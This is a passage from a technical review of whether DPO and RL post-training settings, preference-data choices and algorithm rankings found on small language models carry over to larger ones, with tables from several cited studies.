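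At 1.7B, the best settings for the two data sets had the same learning rate, so the regrets there come only from using the wrong beta. Using the Dolci beta on UltraFeedback gave a regret of 0.25, and using the UltraFeedback beta on Dolci gave 0.11. Combining the transfer results across sizes with those across data sets allows a similar comparison at larger sizes. The table gives the regret on Dolci at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

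| Qwen3 model | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 0.997 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 0.287 | 1.00 |

This learning rate was too high for the 4B and 8B models. Raising beta, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model, barely helped at 4B, and at 8B it turned a mediocre setting into the worst of the nine. A higher beta evidently does not simply make up for a higher learning rate. Each figure comes from a single run, but the jump from 0.287 to 1.00 at 8B makes it risky to assume that beta hardly matters. Chen and colleagues found the KL coefficient easy to transfer, but it had little effect on accuracy in their maths runs.

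Mahadik and colleagues used DPO loss to select beta, searching from 0.01 to 1 for the four larger models and from 0.05 to 1 for the smallest. The selected beta was 0.053 at 0.6B and between 0.011 and 0.064 at the other sizes, with no steady trend. Because the loss itself depends on beta, the selected values may not give the best quality. The team concludes only that the preferred beta stayed low. Thinking Machines' general advice is to try a higher value first, 0.1, and it gives no adjustment for model size.

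### Equal numbers in different losses

The same beta may mean something quite different in another algorithm. DPO, IPO and SLiC all compute their losses from $\beta\Delta$, but in different ways. IPO's loss is $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$, which is smallest when $\Delta$ is $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at a beta of 0.1. SLiC's loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta\Delta)$, which is zero once $\Delta$ reaches $1/\beta$. DPO's loss on a single pair keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, and at $\Delta = 1/\beta$ the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is still 0.27, more than half its starting value. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO generally reached lower KL than DPO at the same beta, as one would expect from these formulas.

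Response length causes a larger mismatch. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. The Tulu 3 team's version divides each sum by the number of tokens, which gives

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response. If both responses have 300 tokens, a beta of 3 in this loss has the same effect as 0.01 in standard DPO. With 150 tokens each, it has the same effect as 0.02. When the two lengths differ, no single conversion works. For a preferred response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 200, the same beta of 3 gives weights of 0.0075 and 0.015.

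In standard DPO, the effect of a given beta also depends on response length. A change of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 100 tokens and 100 nats over 1,000, so the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ shrinks much sooner on long responses. If UltraFeedback's responses are shorter than Dolci's, that could partly explain why a higher beta worked better on UltraFeedback. Mahadik and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

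SimPO (simple preference optimization) also averages over tokens, but it leaves out the reference model and requires the preferred response to win by a margin $\gamma$. Its loss applies $-\log\sigma$ to

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma$$

In SimPO, beta sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in average log-probability. It doesn't pull the policy towards a reference model, so copying a beta from DPO isn't justified even at the same model size.

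In GRPO, the effective strength of the KL penalty depends on how capable the model is, because dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the rewards but not the KL term. If a model solves a problem in four of eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.5 and GRPO doubles the differences in reward. If a stronger model solves it in seven of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 and GRPO triples them. The same KL coefficient therefore gives the stronger model a weaker penalty relative to the original reward.

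### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent recipes, including ScaleRL and the GRPO recipe in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, leave out the KL penalty, so the question doesn't arise for them. ScaleRL trained on maths answers that a program could check. A reliable checker stays just as accurate when the policy moves far from the reference model, which removes one of the main reasons for a penalty. The policy may still lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

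A learned preference reward doesn't have this advantage, and experiments with such rewards give reasons for caution. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which removes the reference model from the objective. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, models of every size tested quickly began to overoptimize, however large or small the bonus was. Runs with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed close to the reference model.

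*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the KL coefficient on Pythia 1B with a learned reward and a variant of GRPO. Higher coefficients kept the policy closer to the reference model but also limited what it could learn. The paper's own method, meant to improve on the penalty, suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. It reached the highest peak in gold reward at a moderate KL. The proposed explanation is that a KL penalty limits all changes equally, including those that would improve the responses.

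Gao and colleagues trained on learned rewards without a KL penalty, but they had a gold reward model to track when quality began to fall. A production team would need regular human or benchmark evaluations to find that point. No published experiment seems to compare training on preference rewards with and without the penalty at several model sizes, so a team that drops it on a small proxy model can't tell from existing work whether the larger model will also do well without it.

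## Whether preference-data choices made on small models hold

In Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs, the best beta depended more on the preference data than on model size. Teams often change their data after tuning on a small model, so they need to know whether the tuned settings will suit the new data. They also need to know whether the examples that helped the small model will help the large one, and whether the best mixture of sources is the same at both sizes.

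### Keeping the settings and changing the data

Mahadik and colleagues ran the same nine settings on Dolci and UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. They measured the regret of using each data set's best setting on the other.

| Qwen3 model | Dolci's best setting, used on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback's best setting, used on Dolci |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
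| 4B | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings for each data set was the worst for the other. The lowest learning rate and beta worked best for Dolci, and the highest of both worked best for UltraFeedback. At 0.6B, the same setting was best for both data sets, so a team that checked this on the 0.6B model would have concluded that it could change the data without retuning.

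As the models grew, the winning learning rate fell on Dolci but stayed at the top of the grid, $4 \times 10^{-6}$, on UltraFeedback, so the gap between the two rates widened. If the true best rate for UltraFeedback at 0.6B was well above the grid, the regret of zero at that size comes from the grid's limits, and a wider search on the small model might have shown that the two datasets need different rates. The rising regret therefore doesn't show that larger models are more sensitive to their data.

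Training was also shorter on UltraFeedback, with 469 updates instead of about 2,031. The square-root rule for training length accounts for only part of the change in learning rate at 8B and 14B. But if successive updates mostly push the weights in the same direction, the distance the weights move grows with the number of updates times the learning rate. To move them as far, the shorter run would need a rate 4.3 times as high. Multiplying $1 \times 10^{-6}$ by 4.3 gives almost exactly the best learning rate on UltraFeedback. The number of updates might therefore account for the whole change in learning rate, whatever the pairs contain. Training on 60,000 random pairs from Dolci would test this.

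The two sets of runs also had different limits on response length. Mahadik and colleagues warn that one pair of data sets can't show how common such reversals are. Still, a team that changes its data usually changes the number of updates too, so it has reason to retune whichever explanation is right. Retuning on a small data set takes fairly little compute. The nine UltraFeedback runs at 14B together took 165 GPU-hours, about as much as one average Dolci run at that size.

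When the best settings depend on the data, the result of comparing two data sets also depends on the settings. In the 70B learning-rate test in *Tulu 3*, the team's earlier data mixture beat its final one at the learning rate from the 8B recipe, but lost to it at the lower rate the team chose. Comparing the mixtures at 70B with only the 8B rate would have led the team to keep the wrong one.

### Difficult pairs and the size of the model

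Developers often filter preference data before training, and the best filter may depend on what the model can already do. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how difficult each preference pair is for a given model. They split the data in half, trained the model on one half with DPO and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process for three random splits, using six training runs in total, and averaged each pair's losses. A high loss means that the model still ranks the pair wrongly, or only slightly prefers the chosen response, after training on similar pairs.

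Four models with 7B to 9B parameters all did better when they trained on only the easier half of UltraFeedback. Label errors don't seem to be the main reason, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help in a test on another data set. Changing the learning rate didn't help either.

The team trained Qwen-2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 14B on a set of about 7,000 pairs, with ten runs per model. They fitted a parabola to the scores to estimate the best share of the pairs to train on, starting from the easiest. The estimate was 64% for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model, so using the 3B model's cutoff for the 14B model would leave out about 1,200 useful pairs. The loss in score may be small, since a parabola is flat near its peak, and three sizes are too few to give a rule for the cutoff.

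The difficulty ranking carried over between model sizes better than the cutoff did. Gao, Li and colleagues trained a 7B model on examples sorted by a 3B model, and the 7B model still benefited, though slightly less than with its own ordering. A team could rank its pairs with a small model, saving six half-length training runs on the large one, and then test a few cutoffs at the target size.

The best cutoff also depends on the goal. Training Mistral 7B on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1%, but its score on GSM8K maths problems fell from 30.4% to 14.5%. Keeping 60% of the pairs brought the maths score back to 28.6%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to many maths pairs being among the difficult ones and to the filtered model often giving correct answers in the wrong format. Gemma 2 9B lost less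 than one point on GSM8K.

### Why a pair can be too hard or too easy

A preference pair teaches a model something useful only if the model can nearly produce the better answer or tell it apart from the worse one. Suppose two long proofs differ in one step, and the model can't follow either. It can still lower its loss on the pair by learning something superficial, such as a preference for shorter proofs, but that won't improve its maths.

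The DPO loss can make this worse, because a pair's weight in the update, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, shrinks only as the model learns the pair. Suppose $\beta\Delta$ has reached 2 for four-fifths of the pairs and is still 0 for the rest. Each learned pair then has a weight of 0.12 and each of the others has 0.5, so the fifth of the data that the model can't learn accounts for just over half of the total weight. A larger model should leave fewer pairs unlearned, which fits the higher cutoff at 14B.

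Pairs can also be too easy. If the model almost never writes anything like the rejected response, making that response even less likely hardly changes its behaviour. Both limits on difficulty should move as models improve, so a filter tuned on a small model may keep pairs that are too easy for the large model and drop some harder ones that it could learn from.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to where those limits lie. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7B or 8B parameters. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled ten responses from the model and averaged their reward-model scores, counting prompts with low averages as hard. They then ran DPO on either the hardest quarter of prompts or an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, and the last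 column is averaged over three random draws.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts were clearly worse than easier ones for the Tulu model but almost as good for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both models were trained from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference must come from their later training. A team can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about data even from a proxy of the target's own size, if the proxy starts from an earlier or weaker checkpoint.

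The two models agreed moderately well on which prompts were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Of the about 15,000 prompts in each model's hardest quarter, more than 9,000 were in both, compared with fewer than 4,000 expected by chance. As in the Qwen-2.5 experiments, one model's ranking was useful for another even though the benefit of filtering differed. The Tulu model did best when trained on only the easiest 30% of prompts, which raised its win rate from 34.4% to 38.9%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would probably gain much less from dropping hard prompts, since it learned nearly as much from them as from the rest.

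### Responses sampled from the policy itself

Many recipes build preference pairs from the policy's own responses (on-policy data). In their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and used the highest-reward response as the preferred one and the lowest-reward response as the rejected one. The *Tulu 3* team found that adding pairs with one response from its 8B SFT model gave better results than using only other models' responses.

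Preference pairs are on-policy only for the model that wrote the responses. Suppose a small model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the best of five responses is labeled preferred and the worst rejected, their rewards will average about 1.16 and −1.16. If a larger model's responses average 1.5 with the same spread, the small model's preferred response is typically worse than the larger model's average response. The larger model would write something as bad as the typical rejected response only about once in 250 attempts. Training it on such a pair would mostly discourage a mistake it rarely makes, and its own common mistakes would be missing from the data.

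A team can reuse the prompts, the number of samples and the reward model with the larger model, but it has to sample and score the responses again. It may also need to recheck the prompts, because their difficulty depends on the model.

Taking better responses from a stronger model isn't a reliable substitute. Xiao and colleagues replaced the preferred responses for the prompts hardest for the Tulu model with ones from Llama 3 70B Instruct. One version of this data gave a win rate of 34.4%, the same as the original pairs, and the other gave 26.1%. They conclude that the quality of the preferred responses wasn't what limited learning on hard prompts.

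### How Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 chose their mixtures

DoReMi uses a small proxy model to choose the pretraining data mixture for a larger model. This gives some reason to think preference mixtures can also be chosen on a small model, but only by analogy. In pretraining, both models learn from the same text, whereas the effect of a preference pair depends on what each model already does after SFT.

*Tulu 3* compared most of its preference mixtures at 8B, then chose different final mixtures for 8B and 70B. The two share 251,519 pairs, which make up 93% of the 8B mixture and 75% of the 70B one. The 8B mixture adds 19,890 pairs designed to teach precise instruction following. The 70B mixture instead adds 82,783 pairs built from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that weren't used in the SFT stage.

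The team appears to have also tested the 70B mixture at 8B, where it averaged 61.55, compared with 62.27 for the best mixture. Following the 8B ranking would have meant dropping the WildChat pairs that ended up in the 70B mixture. But the 0.7-point difference could be chance, because the list of 8B results seems to include the top mixture twice, with scores of 62.27 and 61.25. The 8B tests worked well for finding most of the mixture, but they can't be relied on to rank the last few additions.

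*Tulu 3*'s final preference mixtures beat UltraFeedback at both sizes, by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. *Tulu 3* suggests that the gain was larger at 70B because models weaker than its 70B model wrote most of UltraFeedback's responses. If so, a trial on a small model can show which data set is better but underestimate how much it will help a larger model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models of 7B and 32B parameters, describes a different shortcut. The team developed its recipe on versions of the 7B model, but its reasoning models write long chains of thought, so experiments on preference data took a lot of compute. The team first compared prompt mixtures using ordinary short responses and picked the best three. It then generated responses with full reasoning for those three and kept the mixture that performed best. It also swept the learning rate and the amount of data before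 choosing the final checkpoints. The second test can correct the order of the top three mixtures, but it would miss a good mixture that the short-response trial ranked fourth.

For every prompt in the *Olmo 3* preference data, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, so neither came from the policy. This method, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality within a pair, so the preferred response doesn't have to be better than what the policy could write. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made the *Olmo 3* model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it.

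Preference pairs built this way had similar effects at 7B and 32B. Across the 17 benchmarks that *Olmo 3* reports for both reasoning models, DPO raised the average by 2.2 points at 7B and 2.0 points at 32B. Scores moved in the same direction at both sizes on 14 of the benchmarks, including both tests of instruction following, where they fell. This is good evidence that a way of building preference data can carry over from 7B to 32B, though it doesn't show that the same mixture was best at 32B.

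### Proxies that would have rejected the data

If the *Olmo 3* team had tested delta learning on a 1B proxy, they might have abandoned it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a test on the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, using the prompts from that model's original preference data but new responses from pairs of models. The table shows the change in the 1B model's average score over seven benchmarks.

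| Source of the responses | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Original preference data | +3.18 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | +1.32 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | +0.78 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | +0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | +0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | +0.15 |

The Qwen3 pairing that *Olmo 3* used at 7B and 32B barely helped this 1B model. The prompts, benchmarks and starting checkpoint also differed, and the *Olmo 3* responses included long reasoning, so model size may not be the reason. Still, a team that had tested the pairing only on a small model like this one would have had little reason to try it on a larger one.

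A model's architecture can also make good data look bad. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO with *Olmo 3*'s reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its expert networks. The first attempt left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint, though the same recipe hadn't done so on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts, because it had set them for the much higher learning rates of pretraining and SFT. After the team switched them off, DPO improved the quality of responses and preserved the model's reasoning. A team that tested the data only on a dense proxy would have approved it but missed the fault, and one that saw only the first result on the target model might have blamed the data.

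## Whether rankings of competing algorithms survive a change of size

A team can rescale a learning rate for a larger model but not a choice of algorithm, so comparing DPO with another algorithm at 1B is useful only if the winner also does well at 70B. Two recent studies reached different results. In one, the ranking of the algorithms almost reversed between 1.5B and 7B. In the other, tuning each algorithm separately removed most of the differences at small sizes, which would leave little ranking to carry over to larger models.

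### An order that nearly reversed

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms on the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. All runs used GSM8K problems for training, and the main score is accuracy on that benchmark's 1,319 test questions. The study includes about 240 runs, 100 of which tested DPO variants at 1.5B.

SFT trains the model to imitate the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. DPO, IPO and SimPO use pairs of model-written responses, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs only single responses labelled good or bad. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are versions of GRPO, so the model generates new responses during training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

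| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | not run | not run |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | not run | not run |

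The rank correlation between 1.5B and 7B is −0.9 for the five offline methods. Li calls this a complete reversal, although IPO stayed ahead of KTO. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of +0.90 between the 0.5B and 7B models of the same family on the same benchmark, but they ranked five settings of one algorithm rather than different algorithms. The two results can therefore both be true, though each relies on only five items.

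Most of the reversal comes from SFT, which went from first to last among the offline methods, and SimPO, which went from last to first. DPO, IPO and KTO stayed within about four points of each other at both sizes.

The online methods add little evidence about size. SGRPO had the best score at 1.5B, 3.6 points ahead of SFT, but was 1.5 points behind SFT at 0.5B. The 1.5-point gap is 20 test questions, close to what chance could produce. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solved enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this, because a group of four responses to a problem gives a reward signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, equal to the starting model's accuracy, 58% of groups would be mixed at 0.5B, 77% at 1.5B and 67% at 7B. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true shares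 are lower, but nothing in these figures suggests that online training would stop working at 7B. Without runs at that size, it is unknown whether SGRPO would have kept its lead.

### Whether size caused the reversal

Li used full fine-tuning up to 3B and LoRA at 7B, so the training method changed along with the size. To separate the two, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA.

| Method | 3B, full fine-tuning | 3B, LoRA | 7B, LoRA |
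|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

LoRA made hardly any difference at 3B, and SimPO stayed last, so Li concludes that size caused the reversal. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that LoRA would also make no difference at 7B, which only full fine-tuning at 7B could test. Li describes such runs as infeasible on the available hardware. However, full fine-tuning with AdamW usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 120 GB for this model, and the paper lists eight GPUs with 80 GB each. The runs therefore look possible if a job can use several GPUs.

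The 3B model was also a poor place to check for a LoRA effect, because its strict scores depend so heavily on format that they are weak evidence of how LoRA affects problem solving. It started at 10.7% mainly because it rarely wrote its answers in the required format. The same model scored 62.9% with a more flexible way of finding the answer. On that measure, full fine-tuning made it much worse with every method tested, lowering its score to 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO.

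Li cites the rise in DPO's accuracy with LoRA, from 16.0% at 3B to 83.9% at 7B, as further evidence for the effect of size. But the starting model's accuracy rose by 65 points between those sizes, nearly as much as DPO's 68. The 7B model was already better at the test before Li trained it, and the rise in DPO's accuracy doesn't explain why SimPO overtook SFT.

Training length may also have differed between the sizes. An SFT or SimPO run took about 12 minutes at 3B and 330 minutes at 7B, roughly 27 times as long for a little over twice the parameters. Less efficient use of the hardware could explain this. The listed configuration is three epochs at every size, but the 7B runs may have processed more examples.

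The comparison between SFT and the preference methods is also confounded by their data, since SFT trained on GSM8K's own solutions and the preference pairs came from a model's responses. A 1.5B model that solves 31% of the problems can learn a lot from correct worked solutions. A 7B model that already solves 76% may have little to gain from imitating them, and may even write better ones. SFT gained 23 points at 1.5B and only 0.6 at 7B, which fits this explanation. The change would still depend on model size, but it would be caused by the data rather than the SFT loss. Training SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs would remove the difference in data.

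### Settings that suited some losses better than others

Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method and size, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, so the 7B models, which used LoRA, probably trained with much smaller effective steps than the others. A setting that was too aggressive at 1.5B could therefore have been harmless at 7B.

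SimPO is the method most likely to have had such a setting. With $\delta$ for the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, each pair's weight in SimPO's update is proportional to

$$\sigma(\gamma - \beta\delta)$$

The weight falls below a half when the difference $\delta$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ is the margin and $\beta$ is the coefficient. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SimPO paper recommends a ratio of 0.5. Li used $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 5.

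At a ratio of 0.5, the weight falls to a half once the preferred response's tokens are on average (geometric mean) 1.6 times as likely as the rejected one's, compared with 148 times at a ratio of 5. With Li's settings, a pair's weight starts at 0.62 and is still 0.60 when $\delta$ reaches 1 nat per token. Training therefore keeps updating the model on pairs it has already learned, which could damage its other behaviour.

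Gorbatovski and colleagues also tuned SimPO for maths on Qwen 2.5 7B, and their best $\beta$ was 20, with a ratio of 0.8. With these settings, a pair's weight starts near 1 and falls to 0.02 at the same difference of 1 nat. Their best $\beta$ for DPO on that model was 0.1, the value Li used. The fixed settings in Li's comparison therefore suited DPO fairly well but were probably a bad choice for SimPO.

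A plausible alternative to Li's explanation is that poor settings harmed SimPO during full fine-tuning at small sizes, while smaller effective steps protected it at 7B. The 3B LoRA run counts against this, because SimPO did just as badly there as with full fine-tuning. But format distorted the scores most at 3B, and SimPO got exactly 91 questions right in both runs, so the comparison isn't strong evidence either way.

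The tuned maths runs check SimPO's first place more directly. On GSM8K, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 78.9% for SimPO and 83.0% for DPO with the 7B model, and 85.9% and 87.3% with the 14B model. These scores show that SimPO doesn't generally beat DPO on maths in Qwen 2.5 models of 7B or larger. They don't refute Li's scores, because Gorbatovski and colleagues started from base models and used different training data.

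### Right answers in the wrong format

Li's main scores use strict matching, which counts a correct answer only if the model writes it in the required form. The paper also reports flexible extraction, which typically takes the last number in the response. The next table gives both scores. Its 1.5B figures come from earlier single runs, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
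|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible extraction, SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7 (about nine questions), and DPO moves into first place. The rank correlation between the two sizes changes from −0.9 to −0.3. Li accepts that format contributes to the reversal and suggests that SimPO learns formatting well because it has no reference model.

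Flexible extraction also makes errors. If a model gives the correct answer in the required place and then keeps writing, the extractor can take a later number instead. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one, so this must have happened in some of its responses. Taking the higher of each method's two scores gives 85.8% for SimPO, 85.0% for DPO and 80.3% for SFT. SimPO then leads SFT by about five points and DPO by 11 questions.

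The reversal between SFT and DPO is better supported. SFT beat DPO at 1.5B and lost to it at 7B, by at least three points on both measures each time. Whether SimPO beat DPO at 7B depends on how the answers are scored.

The repeated runs at 7B can't settle the ranking, because a software fault gave every seed the same data order and made the runs identical. When Li fixed the fault and repeated the 1.5B runs, SimPO's accuracy fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7% over three seeds. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so the zero variation reported there doesn't show that the scores are stable.

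### Twenty versions of DPO

The same paper compares 20 preference losses at 1.5B, with five runs of each. None was significantly better than standard DPO after a correction for the 19 comparisons. Li concludes that changing the loss function improves results by only about one percentage point and that practitioners can safely use standard DPO. If so, it would hardly matter whether the ranking of losses carried over to larger models.

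Five runs are too few to support that conclusion. Li says they give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the standard calculation starts from

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.26$$

This is roughly the expected value of the test statistic, and the threshold for significance with eight degrees of freedom is 2.31. The chance of crossing that threshold is about 20%. With Li's correction, which lowers the significance level to 0.26%, the chance of a significant result falls to about 2%. A variant would need to differ from DPO by more than three standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test.

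Several variants may therefore have been better than DPO by amounts that matter. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds an imitation term to a preference loss, averaged 53.9% and DPOP averaged 53.6%, compared with 49.8% for DPO. Neither difference passed the corrected test, but both are about four points, much more than the one point Li attributes to the loss function. ORPO's imitation term may have helped, since plain SFT also did well at 1.5B.

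SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li says the variants used their published default settings, but the paper lists SimPO settings whose margin-to-$\beta$ ratio is ten times the recommended value. In the training records, twelve variants ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, yet every variant's accuracy differed between runs. This is unexplained, because with decoding that always picks the likeliest token, identical training should normally give identical answers.

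The ranking was also specific to the training task. On MATH, the accuracies of five 1.5B models ranged only from 26.5% to 27.0%. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the models. SimPO's rise from last on GSM8K to second on MATH is therefore not evidence of another reversal.

### What tuning each method does

Gorbatovski and colleagues instead searched for good settings for every method at every size. They compared eight losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and usually three or four learning rates for each. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, meaning they separately raise the score of a preferred response and lower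 that of a rejected one.

ORPO and ASFT normally have no $\beta$, so the team added one to each and moved their imitation terms into a separate SFT stage. On a summarization task with Llama 3.2 3B, tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 percentage points, to 87.2%. The other seven methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. Without this tuning, ASFT would have looked far worse than the other methods at 3B, when it was only slightly behind.

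The team also trained Llama models on UltraFeedback and Qwen 2.5 models on maths pairs. The table shows the percentage scores for each method: length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama models, and average accuracy over six maths benchmarks for the Qwen models.

| Method | Type | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
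| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |

At 3B, all eight methods were within 1.1 points of each other, so they could hardly be ranked. At 8B, they were spread over 7.4 points, and every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B, on the maths benchmarks at 14B, and on the other chat tests at 8B.

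Rankings carried over better here than in Li's study. The rank correlation, calculated from the unrounded scores, is 0.43 between the two Llama models and 0.76 between the two Qwen models. DPO came first at the smaller size in both families. Choosing it would have led to a regret of 0.19 at Llama 8B, where it was 1.4 points behind the best method, and zero at Qwen 14B. The low regrets are encouraging, but the Llama correlation is weak evidence, since two unrelated orderings of eight methods would have a correlation of at least 0.43 about 15% of the time.

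A near-tie at a small size can also be misleading. ASFT was only 0.8 points behind DPO at 3B but six points behind at 8B. The order was the same at both sizes, but a team that treated the 3B result as a tie, and chose ASFT because it doesn't need a reference model, would have ended up with a worse 8B model.

The ranking of the methods changed less with model size than their best settings did. DPO's best $\beta$ fell from 0.01 at Llama 3B to 0.003 at 8B, and from 0.1 at Qwen 7B to 0.05 at 14B. On maths, four of the eight methods did best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with the 7B model, but none did with the 14B model, where seven did best at $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Because the team retuned the methods at each size, the positive correlations don't show that a team could copy both an algorithm and its settings to a larger model.

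### Why pairwise losses may pull ahead

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the growing gap by what the two kinds of loss do to the average score of a prompt's responses. Suppose that the preferred response has score $r_w$ and the rejected one $r_l$. DPO's loss on the pair depends on $r_w - r_l$, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. ASFT's loss, leaving out $\beta$, is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

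If both scores rise by a small amount, this loss changes in proportion to

$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

When both scores are 2, the expression is about +0.76, so lowering both would reduce the loss. When both are −2, it is about −0.76, so raising both would reduce the loss. Neither shift helps the model tell the two responses apart. The team suggests that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity on these shifts, leaving less for pairs that are hard to rank.

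A toy experiment compared pairwise and pointwise losses using a network with one hidden layer of one to eight units. When some prompts had higher scores overall, the two types of loss gave similar accuracy with one unit, but pairwise losses were clearly better with three. The difference disappeared with more than four units, because the network had enough capacity to learn both the differences between prompts and the ranking of responses. Without the differences between prompts, all the losses did equally well at every network size.

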